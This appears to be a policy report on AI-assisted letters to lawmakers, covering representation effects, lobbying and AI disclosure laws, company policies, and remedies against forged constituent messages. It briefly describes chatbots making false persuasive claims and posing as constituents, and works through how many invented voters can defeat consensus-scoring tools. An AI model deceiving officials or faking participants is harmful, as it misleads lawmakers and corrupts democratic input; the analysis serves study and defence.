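Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, describe evidence that AI can help disadvantaged people. When researchers added language models to political discussions among Afghan men and women, the women contributed a wider range of ideas. Workplace studies found that language models brought less skilled workers closer to the level of more skilled colleagues. Both results fit the claim that AI helps disadvantaged people most, though neither concerned letters to lawmakers.

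AI assistance could change a lawmaker's mail. Suppose a plan to cut a bus route affects 1,000 people, 200 of whom are confident writers.

| Situation | Letters from 200 confident writers | Letters from 800 others | Confident writers' share of letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| With AI | 24 | 64 | 27% |
| With AI and a fee for each letter | 20 | 16 | 56% |

Confident writers are 20% of those affected, so AI makes the mail much more representative. The fee undoes more than half of that improvement. But although AI could make mail a better sample of opinion, each letter now takes less effort, so mail could also become a worse measure of how strongly people hold their views. No study has measured which effect is larger.

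Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, widely available persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. Good Authority's essay recommends this kind of additional lobbying. It is less clear that these groups could match paid lobbyists, because AI doesn't supply the access and connections that clients pay for.

AI-assisted letters also serve the right to petition the government, which the First Amendment protects in the United States. People who couldn't write have long had friends, clerks or lawyers write their petitions, and the requests still counted as their own. If officials could discard every letter that AI helped to write, the people who most need help writing would be hurt most. However, the right belongs to real people, so it doesn't protect a company that invents petitioners. It also doesn't oblige lawmakers to agree to what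 people ask.

The same goes for letters that supporters copy from a union or an environmental group. Citizens can't study every subject, so they rely on organisations they trust. A member who adopts her union's letter may know little about the clause it mentions but still have a good reason to support the union's position.

The case is weakest on whether better writing leads to more influence. On the petition site that gave users an AI tool, petitions were better written but no more successful. A better letter doesn't stand out when everyone else's improves too. AI probably lets more people take part, but there is hardly any evidence yet that lawmakers then do more of what those people want.

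### Power for buyers or for builders

Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power if it becomes common. The best systems could go to those who can pay for them, such as large companies, political campaigns and governments. Or everyone could have access to the same systems, and power would go to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

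The buyers' advantage probably depends more on reaching people than on having the best model. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital messages vary much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A campaign with an excellent model might move 1,000 people by 13 points each. A rival whose older model moved people by only 10 points would have almost eight times the total effect if it reached 10,000. So a rich campaign can still win when both sides use the same chatbot, because it can pay for a larger audience.

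The companies that build popular chatbots control models that hundreds of millions of people use each week, but it is less certain whether they could turn this into political power. In the basic income experiment, eight weeks of secret instructions to the chatbot barely changed users' opinions, and users rated it as more biased. A company might have more effect by refusing to help one side. If all the leading companies blocked their models from writing material for a tenants' campaign but let them help landlords, the tenants would have to write by hand the kind of material that landlords could produce in minutes.

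Even developers who want to be neutral must decide when a model should take a side and when it should present several views. Summerfield and colleagues note that some developers have asked the public for advice, and warn that companies may end up making decisions about AI's role in society that democratic governments should make.

Subsidies for small groups could reduce the buyers' advantage, but giving everyone the same model would not reduce the advantage of the company that built it. Kolodny's standard suggests that this company's power is a problem even when the company is fair, because everyone else depends on it to stay fair. Rival suppliers and open-weight models limit this power, but they would limit it less if the leading companies adopted similar policies on a subject such as their own regulation.

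AI developers also influence whether persuasion is honest. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less so. People were about as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones. If audiences can't tell the difference, accuracy depends on the companies that train the models and the campaigns that use them. But even imperfectly accurate AI would improve public debate if it were better than the advocacy it replaces, much of which is already selective or misleading.

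### Whether an emergency justifies deceit

Some advocates think AI could kill everyone. Suppose one of them believes that forged letters would raise the chance of a strict law by one percentage point, and that the law would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 8 billion people, or 800,000 lives on average. She may think misleading a few legislators is a small wrong by comparison.

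This argument has some support in democratic theory, since many philosophers accept that other values can outweigh a duty to respect democratic decisions. A citizen might normally have a duty to her fellow citizens to accept a vote for war, but a stronger duty to the people an unjust war would kill. An advocate could likewise claim a stronger duty to foreigners and future generations, who have no vote on how a country regulates AI.

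Secrecy alone doesn't settle whether a campaign weakens democratic legitimacy. On the standard view, civil disobedience is a public, non-violent breach of the law by people willing to accept the penalty. Some philosophers, including Candice Delmas, argue that covert or anonymous lawbreaking can also be justified when it serves justice or democratic equality. Forging letters to lawmakers is importantly different because it interferes with their judgement of the cause, while a protester who breaks the law and hides from the police still leaves them free to judge it.

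Opponents can claim the same licence to deceive, since someone who believes that regulation will hand victory to a hostile power can also describe the stakes as enormous. If both sides forge letters, lawmakers will stop believing any letters. This is a strong objection to a public rule that permits deceit in emergencies, but a weaker one against a lone advocate who acts in secret and isn't copied. It also doesn't show that the two sides are equally right about the danger.

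Advocates may be wrong about the danger or the remedy. For instance, a strict law could move AI development to a less careful country. But uncertainty alone doesn't refute the calculation. If the law had a 60% chance of reducing the risk by one point and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the forged letters would still save 160,000 lives on average. A better version of this reply starts from Christiano's point that everyone's judgement is fallible and biased. Open debate gives opponents a chance to find an advocate's mistakes, but they can't answer evidence that they don't know is fake. This reply doesn't cover the case in which open debate would take too long.

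Exposure of forged letters could destroy the trust that advocates need. Suppose the letters raise a law's chance of passing by one percentage point if nobody finds out and lower it by ten if somebody does. Sending them then helps the law only if the chance of exposure is below about 9%. Nobody knows the real chance, and exposure can also come too late to affect the decision. The Los Angeles Times published its investigation of the gas-heater emails eight months after the board had rejected the rules. The risk of exposure also gives campaigns a reason to avoid getting caught, which they could do without being honest.

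A law won by deceit may also be easier to repeal. Legislators who voted for it because they believed in invented supporters would have little reason to defend it, and its opponents could attack how it passed as well as what it does. This is plausible, but no study seems to have tested it. There is some evidence against it, since Baumgartner and colleagues found that existing policy usually survives, and a new law becomes existing policy as soon as it passes. Later repeal would also matter less if an advocate needed only a few years' delay while researchers made AI safer.

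Someone who finds all four replies incomplete must still explain why deceit would work. The trials in which constituent contact worked concerned obscure bills with little organised opposition, whereas a law to prevent a global catastrophe would attract both attention and opposition. An advocate who saved deceit for emergencies would therefore usually use it where it was least likely to succeed. The main exception would be a technical clause that hardly anyone else had noticed.

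## Disclosure laws, company policies and changes to lawmakers' inboxes

Most laws on lobbying and AI regulate paid lobbyists, automated accounts or AI products. Few depend on whether the person named on a letter agreed to send it.

### The right to petition

The First Amendment right to petition covers a letter that AI drafted for a constituent. A Congressional Research Service report (2008) explains that the Constitution also protects organised and anonymous advocacy. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from punishing the NAACP, a civil rights group, for withholding its membership list, because exposure could scare people away from joining. In 1995 it struck down an Ohio law that made authors put their names and addresses on leaflets about a local tax vote.

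The Supreme Court upheld federal disclosure rules for paid lobbying in 1954, and the Congressional Research Service thought in 2008 that a narrow law making firms report paid grassroots campaigns would probably survive too. A group could seek an exemption if its members were likely to face harassment. The 2008 conclusion is less secure now, because in 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors.

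None of this protects forgery. In the Ohio case the Court noted that states can punish fraud directly. New York's attorney general did so in 2021, when three companies that had supplied fake net neutrality comments agreed to pay more than $4 million.

### Federal lobbying law

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires paid lobbyists to register and report on their work for each client. According to the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, the Act counts someone as a lobbyist if a client pays her, she contacts officials more than once for that client, and lobbying takes up at least 20% of her work for the client over three months. Research counts towards the 20% if she intends to use it when contacting officials.

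Registration also depends on money. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House exempts a firm that earns no more than $3,500 a quarter from a client for lobbying, and an organisation that spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on its own lobbying. The Secretary and the Clerk receive the reports but can't enforce the law, which is the job of the federal prosecutor in Washington.

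AI could take some people out of the Act's coverage without reducing their lobbying. Suppose an employee works 400 hours for a client in three months and spends 100 of those hours (25%) on lobbying. If AI cuts the lobbying work to 60 hours and nothing else changes, her share falls to 60 of 360 hours (17%), and she no longer counts as a lobbyist even though lawmakers receive the same briefs and emails as before.

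The Act does not cover a constituent who writes for herself, because she has no client. A hired firm that emails Congress in a resident's name without permission is arguably contacting officials for its client, so it might have to register. Even then, the Act would require the firm to file a report, but not to get the resident's permission.

The larger gap is in grassroots lobbying. A firm that only gets members of the public to write doesn't have to register, however much its client pays. In 2007 the Senate considered making such firms register once their fees passed a quarterly threshold, but voted 55 to 43 to remove the provision. Even that proposal would have exempted organisations that used their own staff and volunteers to mobilise people. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) reports that paid grassroots campaigns are still largely missing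 from federal lobbying reports and that Congress has shown little interest in changing the law.

Some states go further. *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots Grasstops and Public Affairs Campaigns*, a guide from the law firm Wiley, says that spending more than $5,000 on a letter-writing campaign about legislation can trigger registration in New York. California requires groups that do only grassroots work to report certain spending above the same amount. At the earlier estimate of $1,650 for 22 calls in a district, an AI-assisted campaign could target three legislators for $4,950, which is below both thresholds.

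### Two Californian laws on AI and bots

California's bot law, quoted in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive someone in order to sell something or "influence a vote in an election". It does not cover a chatbot that poses as a constituent to change a senator's vote on a bill. A 2025 bill would have made bots identify themselves whatever their purpose, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025). LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) shows that the bill stalled in committee that August.

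A newer Californian law, SB 1159, deals with consent more directly. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and like most Californian laws it should take effect on 1 January. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) bars anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted a government agency. It also makes clear that AI systems aren't "persons" under the state's main laws on public records, meetings and rulemaking. People may still use AI for their own contact with government if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

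The ban has three weaknesses. The section that contains it sets no penalty. The section also doesn't define "governmental agency", so the ban may not cover a forged letter to a legislator. Finally, the ban applies only to forgery with AI. CiviClick denies using AI in the gas-heater campaign, so in a similar case a prosecutor would have to prove both that the names were false and that somebody used AI to write the emails. A ban on false names by any method would avoid that problem.

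SB 1159 also lets agencies check for AI with tools that developers must provide under another state law. These tools cover audio, images and video, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), so they won't help an agency with a suspicious email. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* describes hidden marks for the same three kinds of content.

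Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed an earlier version of the bill. They argued that officials could find out who had used AI only by questioning people, and pointed out that Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias. The final text addresses part of this objection by protecting individuals' own use of AI. A coalition of local governments that supported the bill overstated the evidence for it, telling the committee that "many" people had denied sending emails to the South Coast regulator, when three had.

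### Britain and the European Union

Britain's lobbying register, created by a 2014 act, covers consultants whom clients pay to communicate personally with ministers or the most senior civil servants. It excludes organisations' own lobbyists and contact with ordinary MPs, so ControlAI's staff fell outside it for both reasons when they briefed backbenchers. The register also excludes constituents' letters to MPs, whether real or forged.

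The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The ban covers deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Using AI to invent constituents is deceptive, but a regulator would also have to show that misleading the lawmaker was likely to do significant harm, which would be difficult for most votes.

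The EU AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for its main transparency duties. Developers must ensure that chatbots tell people they are AI, unless that is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving developers of systems already on the market more time to add the marks. People who publish AI text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it, unless somebody has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. A private letter to a legislator isn't published, so it needs no visible label.

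| Rule | AI-drafted letter sent with the person's consent | AI-drafted letter sent without it |
|---|---|---|
| First Amendment | Protected | Fraud has no protection |
| Lobbying Disclosure Act | A firm that only organises letters needn't register | The firm might have to register, but the Act doesn't ban the letter |
| California bot law | Outside the law | Outside the law, unless it concerns a sale or an election |
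| California SB 1159 | Allowed at an ordinary volume | Banned if the recipient is a "governmental agency" |
| UK lobbying register | Outside the register if it goes to an MP | The same |
| EU AI Act | No visible label needed | Banned only if significant harm is likely |

### What AI companies allow

AI companies can set stricter rules than the law does, and their rules differ. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. A month earlier, Anthropic had replaced its broad ban on lobbying and campaign content with a narrower one on deceptive or disruptive political uses and on targeting voters. Read literally, OpenAI's rule would bar a campaign from using its models to draft letters even for supporters who had agreed to send them, while Anthropic's would bar only forged letters.

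There is little evidence on how companies enforce their rules, and no company seems to have published figures on accounts it closed for lobbying. The Next Web's report that outside groups draft bills with ChatGPT suggests that OpenAI either interprets its rule narrowly or rarely enforces it against them.

A company would also struggle to enforce a rule about consent. A request for 300 different letters against a bill looks much the same whether 300 supporters asked for help or none did. A campaign that lost its account could switch to an open-weight model, and no company would then see its requests.

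### Labels and sponsors

A lawmaker can learn from an AI label how somebody produced a text, and from sponsor disclosure who organised or paid for a campaign. If a gas company hires people to write letters by hand for willing residents, only sponsor disclosure would show that the letters weren't spontaneous. An immigrant who uses a chatbot to improve the English in her own letter has no sponsor to disclose, and an AI label, though accurate, might lead an aide to take her less seriously.

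AI labels are most useful when lawmakers need to know whether they are talking to a person, as in a live chat with a supposed constituent. They are less useful on a policy argument, which was just as persuasive with an AI label in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. A sponsor's name gives lawmakers a reason to look for bias and missing facts.

Neither kind of disclosure shows whether the person named on a letter agreed to it. In the South Coast case, the board could have known who paid for the emails without knowing how many of the senders were willing.

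The most useful sponsor report would also include the number of people the campaign had contacted. In the South Coast case, that number would have shown the board how many people had ignored the appeal. Such a report wouldn't need to name any supporters, which would avoid most of the danger that the Supreme Court saw in Alabama's demand. Small groups would still have to keep records and file forms, so a reporting threshold is reasonable even if some campaigns stay just below it.

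### Confirming that senders agreed

Lawmakers' offices can change how they receive and count messages without waiting for new laws, though each remedy has some drawback for honest citizens.

| Remedy | What it helps an office learn | Main cost to honest citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming senders | Whether the named person agreed | An extra step and less privacy |
| Sponsor disclosure | Who organised the messages | Paperwork for small groups |
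| Limits or fees | Very little | Some people can't afford to take part |
| Random-sample poll | How many people hold each view | Most people aren't asked |
| Deliberative town hall | What people think after discussion | An evening of their time |
| Grouping by viewpoint | Which arguments exist and who shares them | Their numbers count for less |

Of these measures, only confirmation directly addresses forged names. The South Coast regulator tried it after the emails had arrived, but too few people replied. An office could instead send each writer a link and count the message only if the writer clicks it.

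Suppose an office receives 1,000 genuine emails and 250 forged ones. If 70% of the genuine senders click the link, and somebody clicks it for only 4% of the forgeries, the office would keep 700 genuine emails and 10 forged ones. The forged share would fall from 20% to just over 1%, but the office would also lose the emails of 300 real constituents, who might be older or less comfortable with technology than the rest. These figures are invented, but an office could measure its own losses by phoning some of the people who didn't click.

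The link is useless if the campaign controls the email address, as with the South Coast emails that shared a CiviClick address. The office would then have to reach the resident through a phone number or postal address found independently, which takes more staff time.

Asking for a postcode is easier for everyone, but a campaign with a voter database already has voters' postcodes. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant quoted in Planning Magazine, still prefers small checks like this because people may not comment if they fear a leak of their data. Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and public participation, suggests that officials could verify people first and then let them comment anonymously. Secure digital identity would make that more reliable. Schmitz and colleagues note that more than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity system, though the quality varies greatly.

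### Limits and fees

A fee for writing to a legislator would charge people for using their right to petition. A cap of one message per person on each bill is fairer, but an office can enforce it only if it knows who is writing. Schmitz and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests don't help with very long ones, and that the picture puzzles websites use to keep out bots no longer work reliably.

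Officials can also regulate intermediaries instead of citizens. In the Netherlands, companies were filing objections to property valuations on residents' behalf. A change in the law stopped the companies from collecting fees on certain requests, but residents could still object. A similar rule for advocacy might forbid contracts that guarantee results, as Klink said CiviClick's contracts did. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a firm could respond by charging a flat fee and promising results informally.

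### Polls and town halls

A campaign can't enter a random-sample poll by sending more messages, because the office chooses whom to ask. An online poll that anyone can join lacks this protection. A random-sample poll of 400 people has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The New Mexico experiment suggests that timely polling can influence legislators' votes.

A deliberative town hall lets a member hear what constituents think after they have learned about an issue and questioned her. Michael Neblo and his colleagues have run field experiments on online versions for 19 years, inviting ordinary constituents instead of relying on volunteers. Neblo testified to Congress in December 2025 that previously disengaged people prepared for the events, turned up and contributed. He said 94% of participants called them "very valuable for our democracy" and would take part in another. The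 format has worked with more than 7,000 people.

Neblo contrasts the 94% with the 13% of citizens who trust Congress, but the 94% comes from attendees rating an event and the 13% from the general public rating an institution. He also reports mostly on effects on citizens, such as higher trust and turnout, and less on whether members voted differently afterwards. In one of his team's experiments, members of Congress persuaded constituents at online town halls, so influence can also run the other way.

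Moses, Neblo and Minozzi (2025), in *Constituent Engagement Survey Results*, asked about a related idea, in which randomly selected citizens meet online to discuss policy and their member of Congress receives the results. About 67% of respondents thought this would be more legitimate than the current process, and 10% thought it would be less legitimate. The survey also found that 58% said they were likely to attend an online town hall, while 31% said they would use a chatbot on a member's website. Actual attendance would surely be lower, because people overstate their civic activity.

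The main obstacle is staff time. Neblo says offices that tried the events valued them but couldn't hold them regularly. He proposes using AI to handle routine requests and sort mail so staff have more time to talk to constituents, though an office could just as easily use that time for something else.

### Counting viewpoints instead of messages

Polis, an open-source tool used in Taiwan, is the kind of software RadicalxChange recommends for finding common ground. People write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike, then scores each statement as common ground, roughly by multiplying together the shares of each group that agree with it.

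Suppose 120 residents discuss a bus lane and fall into a group of 100 drivers and a group of 20 bus users.

| Statement | Drivers who agree | Bus users who agree | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the bus lane | 90 of 100 | 2 of 20 | 92 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Run it only at rush hour | 70 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 82 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |

The software ranks the compromise well ahead of cancellation, which comes first in an ordinary count. RadicalxChange concludes that "volume buys nothing", because adding 10,000 fake drivers who vote only for cancellation raises that option's score from 0.09 to just 0.10, even though almost all the drivers then agree with it.

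The formula doesn't fully support that claim, because a campaign can also vote against its rivals. If the fake drivers also reject the compromise, about 330 of them are enough to pull its score below cancellation's. Software could limit this by capping the influence of very similar voters, whether real or fake.

A subtler campaign would need even fewer fakes. It could add 15 invented bus users who all support cancelling the lane but otherwise vote like the other bus users. Seventeen of 35 bus users would then favour cancellation, giving it a score of 0.9 × 0.49, or 0.44, against 0.42 for the compromise. The smallest group is the easiest to infiltrate, and AI is good at inventing people with varied and consistent opinions. RadicalxChange recognises that someone could fake diversity and relies on checks of where messages come from to catch it, so offices would still need to verify senders.

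Letters also lack the votes that the method needs. A letter about a bus lane doesn't show what its writer thinks of other people's proposals. An office would have to ask the writer to vote on a list of statements, which takes more of her time, or let AI guess her views from the letter, which could put her in the wrong group.

RadicalxChange describes these tools as tested and cites places that have used them, such as Taiwan and Bowling Green, Kentucky, but it gives no results from controlled trials. It has proposed a pilot in five to ten volunteer House offices from both parties to measure staff hours saved and the accuracy of the summaries. During the pilot, researchers could also test resistance to gaming by adding invented constituents to a copy of the data and counting how many it takes to change the summary.
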